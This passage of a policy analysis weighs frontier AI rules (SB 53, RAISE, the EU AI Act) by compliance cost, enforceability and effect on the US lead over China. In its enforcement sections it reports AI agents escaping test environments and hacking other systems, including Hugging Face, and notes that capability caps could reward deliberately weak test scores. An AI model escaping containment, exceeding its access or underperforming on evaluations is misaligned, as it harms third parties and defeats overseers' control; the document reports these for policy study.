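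The most detailed estimate is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It priced the duties in the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the strictest version then under negotiation, rather than those in the Act that passed. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it assumed five extra staff running internal tests for three months at San Francisco salaries (€362,500), an outside evaluation (about €101,000) and documentation with a quality management system (€360,000). The total is about €824,000, or 1.34% of the investment in the model. For a model trained with 100 times as much compute (10^26 operations), the total is only about 70% higher, at €1.41 million, or 0.07% of the investment.

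This is the pattern to expect from a fixed cost, but the think tank partly assumed it by keeping the documentation cost the same for every model and making internal tests a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. The think tank also wanted stricter rules, and it chose a large denominator. Its "investment" figure includes buying all the chips and comes to almost €2 billion for a 10^26 model. *SB 53 FAQs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate of $70 million for a training run of that size in mid-2024, presumably because the estimate counts the cost of the chips only for the time the run uses them. Against $70 million, €1.41 million is about 2%, which is some thirty times the think tank's percentage but still small.

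The bigger omission is delay. The Future Society assumed that a 10^26 model would need three months of outside evaluation and would fail the first attempt 90% of the time, so it would need 1.9 evaluations on average. The Parliament's draft required developers to comply before putting a model on the market, so under these assumptions a release could be delayed by almost six months. The study includes €410,000 for the evaluators and the staff who help them, but not the cost of the delay.

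Nobody seems to have published an estimate of compliance costs for the final EU rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complained of "a disproportionate burden" in the Code of Practice, but the statement quoted in IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025) includes no figure.

The Illinois audit also appears to have no public price. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must check a developer's compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls. This work differs from testing a model, so The Future Society's figures for outside evaluation are only a loose guide. If an audit took 5,000 hours at $500 an hour, it would cost $2.5 million.

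### A worked example

Suppose a developer earns $500 million a year, the threshold for the state laws' full duties. Ten compliance staff at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, or 0.6% of revenue. They would provide 20,000 hours of work, seven times the chatbots' highest estimate for RAISE. Halting all sales for a month would cost about $42 million, fourteen times as much as the staff.

For a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue, a hundred compliance staff would cost $30 million, or 0.1% of revenue, while a one-month halt would cost $2.5 billion.

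A halt to all sales is an extreme case. A release gate normally delays a new model while the old ones stay on sale, so the developer loses only what the new model would have added. Suppose that loss is 20% of revenue.

| Cost | Developer with $500 million in revenue | Developer with $30 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance staff for a year | $3 million (0.6%) | $30 million (0.1%) |
| All sales halted for a month | $42 million (8.3%) | $2.5 billion (8.3%) |
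| New model delayed by a month | $8.3 million (1.7%) | $500 million (1.7%) |
| New model never built, first year | $100 million (20%) | $6 billion (20%) |

For the larger developer, employing a hundred compliance staff for a year costs about as much as delaying the new model by two days. For the smaller developer, the delay would have to reach 11 days before it cost more than the compliance staff.

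The figures in the last two rows are rough. Some customers will wait for a late model, so the developer recovers those sales. Others will sign up with a rival and stay there, so a month's delay loses the developer more than a month of their revenue. A developer that never builds the model also saves the cost of training it. Saving a $2 billion training budget would reduce the larger developer's first-year loss from $6 billion to $4 billion, before counting the savings from not running the model.

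Disclosure costs a developer a smaller share of its revenue as it grows, while delay and forgone capability cost the same share. The largest developers do most of the frontier training, so their departure would cause the most leakage. They have almost no financial reason to leave over a reporting duty, but a very strong one to leave over a capability cap.

Even $3 million probably overstates what SB 53 adds to a developer's costs, because much of the work is not new. Companies already publish a technical report, called a system card or model card, with new models, and the Act accepts it as compliance if it contains the required information. Safety frameworks also predate the Act. The new work is mostly regular summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports and legal review. The bill's sponsors called the requirements minimal compared with existing voluntary practice. They had an incentive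 to say so, but the model-card clause supports their claim.

### Scott Alexander's one per cent

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to work out whether such costs could make the United States lose its AI race with China. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test frontier models, had budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a developer to do similar tests itself, because companies pay higher salaries. He guessed that training GPT-6, then unreleased, would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, which makes the tests about a thousandth of the total.

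People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested 1% instead. He added perhaps another 1% for future demands such as audits and checks on where chips are. If America can train a model ten times bigger than China's best, a 2% rise in costs reduces that advantage to about 9.8 times.

The arithmetic is right. $25 million is a thousandth of $25 billion (and a three-thousandth of $75 billion), and 10 divided by 1.02 is 9.8. But the share is that small only because the training budget is so large. For a $70 million run, just above the legal threshold, $25 million in tests would be more than a third of the training cost. A developer that size would presumably test less, since SB 53 doesn't prescribe how much testing to do, and one year's tests could cover several models. Still, a direct cost of $25 million falls to 1% of training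 spending only when that spending reaches $2.5 billion.

The 1% figure also includes a guess about the cost of delay. One per cent of $25 billion is $250 million. The tests account for $25 million of that, which leaves $225 million for all the delay and complexity. In the worked example, the larger developer loses that much if its new model is two weeks late. So Alexander's figure is plausible for rules that let a company release on time, but much too low for a rule that holds a model back for three months. The effect of delay on the American lead is a separate question from its financial cost.

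*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, objects that compliance slows down everyone else in a company. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, and the post argues that they hold the business back by far more than that. Alexander replied on the blog that his 1% figure already includes this friction. It does, but it rests on what a few unnamed employees told him, and the post offers no measurement of Facebook's slowdown. The objection does raise the most important question, which is how many days a disclosure law adds to a release, but nobody has measured this.

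Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, goes further than Alexander and argues that well-designed rules often speed up innovation. Much of the research behind that idea concerns environmental regulation, as Abiri acknowledges, so it's weak evidence for frontier AI.

### Many laws at once

Complying with fifty state disclosure laws might be expensive even if complying with one is cheap. *Big Tech Calls for National AI Regulation*, a briefing by the law firm Fisher Phillips, reports that state legislatures had close to 900 AI-related bills pending when OpenAI and Google called for national regulation. But that count includes bills on other topics, such as bias in the AI tools that employers use. Only three states have so far passed laws like SB 53 aimed at frontier developers, and those laws closely resemble each other.

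New York rewrote parts of RAISE to match California's law. The two laws now define catastrophic risk the same way, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The Illinois law "largely tracks" the other two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The state laws still differ. Illinois requires incident reports within 72 hours, like New York and unlike California. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer in Illinois must also run an anonymous channel for employees with concerns, update those employees monthly and give directors quarterly summaries. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), RAISE applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York, whereas California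 framed SB 53 to reach beyond its borders.

A company can deal with most of this by writing one framework and one model report to the strictest standard, and by reporting every incident by the strictest law's deadline. *SB 53 FAQs* argues that an earlier version of the bill would have added little work for a developer that already complied with similar bills in New York and Michigan, and that the EU's Code of Practice calls for more in a safety framework than that version did. If the first law costs $3 million and each further one adds a tenth of that, four laws cost $3.9 million instead of $12 million. The tenth is a guess, and it would be too low if the states' definitions diverged.

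Congress could reduce the overlap or add to it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure* notes that SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a similar or stricter federal law instead. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* says that the June 2026 discussion draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state AI laws. The bills now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place, so a developer might have to satisfy both federal and state law.

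Overlapping rules burden developers much more when they are release gates than when they are disclosure duties. Two states can read the same report, but if two regulators each test a model for a month, one after the other, the developer waits two months. If they test at the same time, the developer waits for the slower one, and either regulator can refuse to allow the release.

### Published statements as a legal risk

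Publishing exposes a company to liability for what it says. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large developer may not mislead the public about whether it follows its own framework. Five violations at the maximum penalty would cost $5 million, which is 1% of revenue for the smaller developer in the example and less than 0.02% for the larger one.

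The Act also reduces the risk by exempting statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, and by letting developers redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why. Legislators also lowered the fines. An earlier RAISE bill would have allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

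Private lawsuits could cost more than the fines. A shareholder, or someone hurt by a model, might use the company's own risk report as evidence in a lawsuit under another law. There seems to be no estimate of what this would cost. It could be large after a disaster, but the company would then face enormous claims even without SB 53, and companies that publish frameworks voluntarily already run much of the same risk. Moving training abroad wouldn't protect a company that still sells its models to Americans. Companies are more likely to respond by writing vaguer reports, which would give the public less information but cause no leakage.

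### Smaller developers

Fixed costs weigh most on small companies. By The Future Society's estimates, compliance costs as a share of investment are about 19 times as high for the developer of the 10^24 model as for the developer of the 10^26 model.

The state laws deal with this mainly through the revenue threshold. Under SB 53, a frontier developer with $500 million or less in revenue must still report critical safety incidents, but its report on a new model could be written in an afternoon, since it need only contain details such as a contact method, the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. RAISE does not cover companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

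A developer whose revenue passes $500 million takes on the full duties all at once. In the worked example, these duties cost 0.6% of revenue, too little to give the developer much reason to stay below the threshold or move abroad.

The revenue threshold weakens the law's safety protections because it spares companies without revenue the heavier duties, even if they train some of the most capable models in the world. The original RAISE bill covered any developer that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. Transformer notes that this would have included companies with large training runs and no revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence, led by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever.

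Europe has no revenue test for its systemic-risk duties. The drafters of the Code of Practice expected its safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 companies at a time, but the think tank interface counted about 33 models that the threshold of 10^25 operations would have caught. One company can own several of those models, so the mismatch may be smaller than it looks. Open-source projects are a harder case. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) warned that the survey could burden them disproportionately, because they don't fit ordinary ideas of who owns a model. A project run by volunteers in several countries may have no legal department to answer the questions, and it could move its official home fairly easily.

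### Rules that tighten

Governments often start with light duties and add to them. Strange Loop Canon calls regulation a ratchet, citing finance after 2008 and aviation after the attacks of September 11, 2001. If that is right, a developer choosing where to build a long-lived data centre should consider the rules it expects later as well as the current ones.

Lawmakers in California and New York weakened their frontier AI bills before they became law. But Illinois enacted an audit duty only nine months after Newsom signed California's SB 53. Tech companies lobbied hard against the audit duty, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Both companies will have to pay for audits but evidently didn't think the duty worth fighting, perhaps because audits are cheap for them or because they expect audits to be harder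 for their rivals.

Alexander argues the opposite, that light rules now may prevent heavy ones later. If light rules reduce the chance of a disaster, they also reduce the chance that a frightened government will overreact. That seems plausible, but nobody can test it yet.

Audits and longer reports raise the fixed cost of compliance, but a large developer can absorb much of the increase. If compliance staff tripled, the developer with $30 billion in revenue would pay $90 million a year, or 0.3% of revenue, while the smaller developer would pay $9 million, a more noticeable 1.8%. The ratchet becomes a serious leakage concern when a reporting duty turns into a requirement that developers must meet before releasing a model. Delaying a new model by one month would cost the larger developer $500 million, more than five times its tripled compliance bill.

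## Enforceability: what an authority must see and whom it can reach

A developer that would lose $500 million from a month's delay has reason to look for a way around the rule. Whether it finds one depends on what the authority must observe to catch it, and on whether the authority's jurisdiction is based on where the developer is located or where it sells. A rule can fail on either count. California can fine a company in San Francisco for a false report but may never learn that the report is false. American intelligence agencies might learn of a forbidden training run in Shenzhen, but no American court could stop it.

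### From a missing report to a hidden training run

SB 53's simplest duty is for a large developer to publish its safety framework on its website, where anyone, including journalists, rivals and the state's lawyers, can check for it. A missing incident report is harder to spot, because someone outside the company has to know an incident happened.

A false report is harder still to detect. Suppose a company writes that its new model gave no useful help with biological weapons in 500 tests. To check this, an official would need the model, the questions, an expert who can judge the answers, and any results the company left out. State officials get much less. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that for models used inside a company, SB 53 and RAISE require summaries of risk assessments instead of the underlying data, and that neither law gives the state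 an independent way to verify them.

Officials may therefore depend on employees for this information. SB 53 mainly protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed the protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer on the training team who noticed a false claim might have no protection under the Act.

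Release gates and licences are easier to police, at least at the moment of release, because a company can't secretly sell a model to millions of people. The regulator can learn of an unapproved release from the news.

A breach of a compute cap is much less visible. Users cannot tell a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations from one trained with half as many. The evidence is in chip purchases and in the logs of the software that assigns work to the chips, and the developer or its cloud provider holds nearly all of it. Electricity use shows that a data centre is busy, but training a new model and running an old one for customers both draw a lot of power. An inspector would have to read the logs and know about every data centre the company uses. Kwon and Casper note that nuclear facilities already have government inspectors on site who see monitoring data in real time. None of the state AI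 laws provides for this kind of inspection.

### Sales and territory

The EU's AI Act applies when a company places a model on the European market, puts a system into service there, or supplies output that people use there. *Red Teaming AI Policy* notes that a provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it, whom officials can hold to account. If Anthropic moved all its staff and chips to Singapore but kept its European customers, its obligations under the Act would not change. It could avoid those obligations only by giving up its European customers, so the strength of a market-based rule depends on how much the market is worth.

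A ban on training usually applies by territory, because training happens in a building, often long before there is anything to sell. A government can inspect that building, seize the chips or cut off the power only if the building is on its own soil. It can also order its own companies to obey the ban abroad. But a French company training in Norway may have no American office, customer or bank account for the United States to threaten.

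Congress could turn a cap on training computation into a market-based rule by forbidding anyone to sell Americans a model trained above it. Foreign developers would then have to choose between the bigger model and their American customers. But American officials couldn't tell from the product how many operations its training took, so they would have to rely on the developer's honesty or on help from the government where the chips are. Smuggled chips in China would make the count even harder. A company that can't escape a market-based rule by moving can still try to arrange its affairs so that the rule doesn't apply. *Red Teaming AI Policy* calls this "avoision", meaning conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, and describes three tiers of it under the EU AI Act. A company can try to stay outside the Act altogether, for instance by putting an employee between the system and the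 decision so that it can argue the system isn't autonomous, or by distancing the system from the European market. Failing that, it can claim an exemption, such as those for open-source models and scientific research. Or it can accept that the Act applies and aim for a category with lighter duties.

The paper cites a troubling precedent for the research exemption in international whaling rules, under which Japan killed about 330 whales a year for research. But the tactics it lists for AI are mostly hypotheses, and the Act was too new for there to be much evidence of their use. Most of them would also weaken the Act's protection without causing leakage, because developers could use them without moving any chips.

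### Why a compute threshold goes out of date

Lawmakers like training compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But compute is a rough guide to capability, and it becomes less reliable each year.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that many used far fewer and that outsiders tend to guess too high, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on LessWrong, states that the figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter there points out that the biggest models, such as Mythos and Fable,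 may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer, since one such model is enough, and it would then have to give the state a safety framework and regular summaries. But the Act requires release reports only for frontier models, so Anthropic may have had no duty under it to publish reports on most of the models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

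Efficiency gains will widen this gap. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put them at about sixfold a year, so a developer can match last year's model with about a sixth of the compute. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take this many after t years:

compute needed = 10^26 ÷ 6^t

That gives 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. After two years, about 830 H100 chips could do the job that takes 30,000 today.

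This is a much more serious problem for a cap than for a disclosure duty, where it is a nuisance. Lawmakers can lower a disclosure threshold, and lowering it too far only causes some unnecessary paperwork. But if a cap stays at 10^26, after a year a developer that obeys it will be getting results that used to take 6 × 10^26. To hold capability still, the government would have to cut the cap sixfold every year, and it would soon be looking for runs that many more companies could afford and that hardly anyone could spot from outside. backslashN thinks Anthropic's disclosure is very bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters.

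The sixfold figure is an estimate of average progress. Leading developers keep their best methods secret, so a company with 830 chips in 2028 might not know how to use them that well. That would give inspectors some extra time, perhaps a year or two, but the threshold would still become less effective.

Outsiders also can't check which models exceed the threshold, because developers seldom publish the number it applies to. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Hannah Ritchie (2026) argues that developers already know this number and could release it right away. Requiring them to publish it would be among the least burdensome disclosure duties.

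### Spending, capability and shares of compute

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), propose regulating the developer instead of the model. The law would apply to a company based on, for example, how much it spends on AI research and development, and could cover how the company runs itself, including what it does with models it hasn't released. This is easier to enforce than a compute threshold because large companies already keep audited accounts, and a company can't escape the law by training its next model more efficiently.

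A spending threshold identifies the leading developers well but can miss others who are dangerous. If last year's frontier model costs a sixth as much to build this year, a small company may be able to build it without reaching the threshold. A disclosure duty can still work despite this gap, because the most worrying new capabilities will probably appear first at the companies that spend the most. But a limit meant to keep a particular capability out of everyone's hands can't work if small companies can build it without being covered.

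Regulators could instead measure the model itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stage of reinforcement learning (lower is better). They would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

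| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against training a model to a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Developers can also shift a model's loss by changing how they train it or how they format the test. Because each company measures loss on its own code, only the slopes of the loss curves are comparable, so a single limit couldn't bind both Anthropic and OpenAI.

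Testing capability directly avoids some of this, but the tests are becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR post, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A legal cap on capability would also change companies' incentives. They now want high scores because customers notice them, but under a cap they would want low scores for models near the limit, and could get them by testing carelessly.

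Audited shares of compute look more practical, since an auditor can count chip-hours without judging how capable a model is. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They could probably check compliance with a limit like the AI Futures Project's 5% if they knew about all of the company's compute, including any it rents abroad. The US government could demand those records from an American company, but it has no such power over a Chinese one.

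### Models that customers never see

When Anthropic published its loss curve, the charts included three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to 机器之心.

Most duties to publish begin only at release. Kwon and Casper show that SB 53 and RAISE both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company need not publish a report on a model it keeps in-house. It must still cover internal use in its safety framework and in its summaries to the state. It must also review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word.

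Europe has a similar gap. Under the Code of Practice, a company must give regulators a detailed report on a model when it places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mostly get a high-level description of the company's processes. Kwon and Casper find an argument in the Act's preamble that a model counts as on the market once the company builds it into a system for its own use, but this part of the Act is untested.

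Internal models also change without any event that a law could use as a trigger. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January and then retrains a little every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, though no single change was big enough to report.

They also note that a regulator can't demand records from a company until it knows that the law covers the company, and it may need those records to find out. New York partly solves this by making large developers register and renew every two years, so the state knows who they are but not what they have built. California has no register. Its absence hardly matters for well-known developers like OpenAI or Anthropic, but it could matter for a secretive newcomer.

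A market-based rule is also weakest against leakage when companies use their models internally. A company could do its most advanced research abroad, sell only older models at home, and report truthfully on everything it sells.

### What officials have enforced so far

SB 53 faced its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California's position was that the hack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. The Act counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen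 it.

There seems to be no public record of a fine under SB 53. In September, a private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over the hack under California's computer-access law rather than SB 53. The group wants a court order against further break-ins, and OpenAI says the case has no merit (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

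California may get stronger enforcement tools. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends wider incident reporting, independent testing from training through deployment, and a power to order emergency shutdowns. It also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap would limit capability in purely internal work, which the state currently has the least information about. Auditors to check compliance may not be available soon, because California's new registry of AI auditors need not be fully running until January 2029 (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*).

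The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. Kwon and Casper read it as covering only systems built solely for scientific research, not the development of commercial models. The Act separately excludes testing before a model reaches the market, which may give the companies a better defence.

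### The August risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models, far more than the summaries California requires. In it, the company revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safety classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), so a company can evidently report in good faith and still be wrong.

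In the public version of its report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this was probably too high but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

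A prosecutor would struggle to call the public sentence false, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers the wrong impression about an important point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

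METR could see this only because Anthropic let it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That concern is fair, and it raises a problem for disclosure laws. If a law forced Anthropic to publish its methods, foreign rivals could copy them and speed up, which would itself be leakage. Giving the evidence to officials in confidence would avoid this, but they would need the expertise to understand it.

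An authority can therefore easily check that a company has made a required disclosure, but it is hard to check that the disclosure is accurate and complete. Disclosure duties cause so little leakage partly because a company doesn't need to leave a country to escape a duty it can meet with a carefully worded sentence. Inspectors with METR's level of access would make the duty more useful, but would also give companies a somewhat stronger reason to do their most secret work elsewhere. That reason would still be weak compared with the incentive to leave under a cap, since an inspected company can keep training.

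## Relative position: how much of a lead each rule costs

A cap would reduce the United States' lead even if every American developer obeyed it and none moved training abroad. Relative position is how far a country's developers are ahead of or behind their foreign rivals. It can mean months of progress (how long ago the leader could do what the follower can do now) or available compute (how many chips each side can use). A rule can reduce one without changing the other. For example, a developer that has to move half its chips from research to serving customers loses months of progress but keeps all its chips.

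### Seven months and nine times the chips

Epoch AI, which produces the capability index described earlier, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In November 2026, Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, LessWrong).

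Other estimates give the gap as a percentage of test scores, which makes it look smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. But scores on many tests can't go above 100. If the best American model rises from 80 to 98 while the best Chinese model rises from 70 to 95, the gap falls from 12.5% to 3%, and the Chinese model could still be seven months behind.

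Epoch AI's index has no such ceiling, so its points convert into months more sensibly, though the rate still changes. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gap equals almost seven months. But Epoch AI also finds that in 2026 the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by 8 points and only four months. That fits a frontier that has lately been rising by about 24 points a year. If so, a country that gives up a month of its lead now gives up more capability than it would have before.

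The American lead may also be getting longer. Chinese developers have relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside China, and the outputs of American models. Washington and the American labs acted against all three in November 2026. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) forecasts that the lead will grow to nine months, from between three and six. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives nine months as an upper limit. The Chinese models that could confirm these forecasts aren't out yet. Seven months seems a fair central estimate for now, but it could easily be wrong by three months in either direction.

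The lead in compute is much bigger. Parrack's analysis for the research organisation Forethought, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), puts it at about 9 to 1. Wang puts it at about 7 to 1, and Scott Alexander put it at 10 to 1 on Astral Codex Ten. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of total capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of 6.4 to 1.

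The estimates differ partly because nobody outside China knows how many chips it has. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there despite export controls. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the servers and cooling, that is roughly a million chips, enough for 35 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations. Still, China is unlikely to close the gap soon by spending. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025.

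### What a delay costs

How much of its lead a country loses depends on two delays:

lead lost = delay at home − delay caused to the rival

A rule shortens a country's lead by the country's own delay minus its rival's, both measured in months of research progress. If the rule doesn't affect the rival, the country loses a month of lead for every month it is delayed. If the rule speeds the rival up, the country loses more lead than its own delay.

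Suppose American developers are seven months ahead. A reporting duty occupies lawyers and a few safety staff while the researchers carry on as before, so the lead stays at seven months.

A release gate that holds each new model for a month also leaves the research lead at seven months, since the company finishes the model on the same day and can use it internally while it waits. But customers can compare only released models, and the lead in those shrinks to six months. For the developer in the earlier example, with $30 billion in revenue, the delay costs about $500 million in sales.

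Suppose a capability limit slows American developers by six months and Chinese developers by two. The United States' lead then shrinks by four months, from seven to three.

| Rule | Delay to research at home | Delay caused to the rival | Research lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | 0 months | 0 months | 7 months |
| One-month wait before release | 0 months | 0 months | 7 months |
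| Six-month capability limit | 6 months | 2 months | 3 months |
| Twelve-month capability limit | 12 months | 4 months | −1 month |

In the last two rows, the rival loses a third of a month for each month lost at home. At that rate, a seven-month lead lasts through ten and a half months of delay instead of seven. The starting lead matters just as much. The six-month limit would use up the whole lead at Epoch's minimum of four months, and would leave ten months at its maximum of 14.

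The lost sales in the second row can also be larger than they look. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two best models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone. A day later, the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that anyone could download it and run it on their own hardware. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the episode did lasting damage to foreign customers' trust, even though the government reversed its decision on one of the models.

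They also note that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter passes requests to many different models, but its figures leave out customers who buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, so the 61% overstates China's share of the whole market. One order in June can't explain most of the rise, but a country can evidently lose customers while its researchers stay just as far ahead.

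### How much China copies

The rival's delay is the least certain number in the table. The AI Futures Project expects it to be positive. Lifland and colleagues argue that if American companies progress more slowly, Chinese companies will have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms and models to steal. An American pause would eventually stop Chinese progress too if that progress came entirely from copying, but wouldn't slow it if none of it did.

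Some evidence supports a position in between. *America First* describes the Chinese labs as extremely talented teams that lag by only months despite having less compute. It also cites researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of how much copying contributed to Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, and concludes that slowing American models would very plausibly slow open models elsewhere. But the newsletter says it is unclear how confident Leech is in the estimate.

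Anthropic emphasizes copying more. In a post about how 2028 might look, it describes "distillation attacks" by Chinese companies and warns that they will catch up if Washington doesn't close the loopholes that let them get compute. Anthropic can see who is querying its models, so it should know a good deal about copying, but it also wants the government to protect its business.

The test results are hard to explain by copying alone. GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking in agentic coding, where a model works through programming tasks by itself. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for it, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Moonshot chose those benchmarks, and K3 came third in an independent ranking, but a developer that only imitated American models would rarely beat them at anything.

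November's restrictions should provide better evidence. If Chinese models are nine months behind in mid-2027 instead of three to six, losing the sources that Washington closed off set them back three to six months. But Chinese developers lost access to chips and to model outputs at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell how much of the change came from distillation. Only the effect of distillation matters for a pause in the United States, because a pause doesn't take away any Chinese chips.

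The effect on the lead also depends on how long a pause lasts. When an American pause begins, a Chinese developer that is seven months behind still has seven months of American progress to copy. A short pause might therefore hardly slow it, and the American lead would shrink by almost a day for each day of the pause. The developer would slow down later, as it caught up and ran out of models to learn from. So a three-month pause would probably delay it by a smaller fraction of the pause's length than a two-year pause would.

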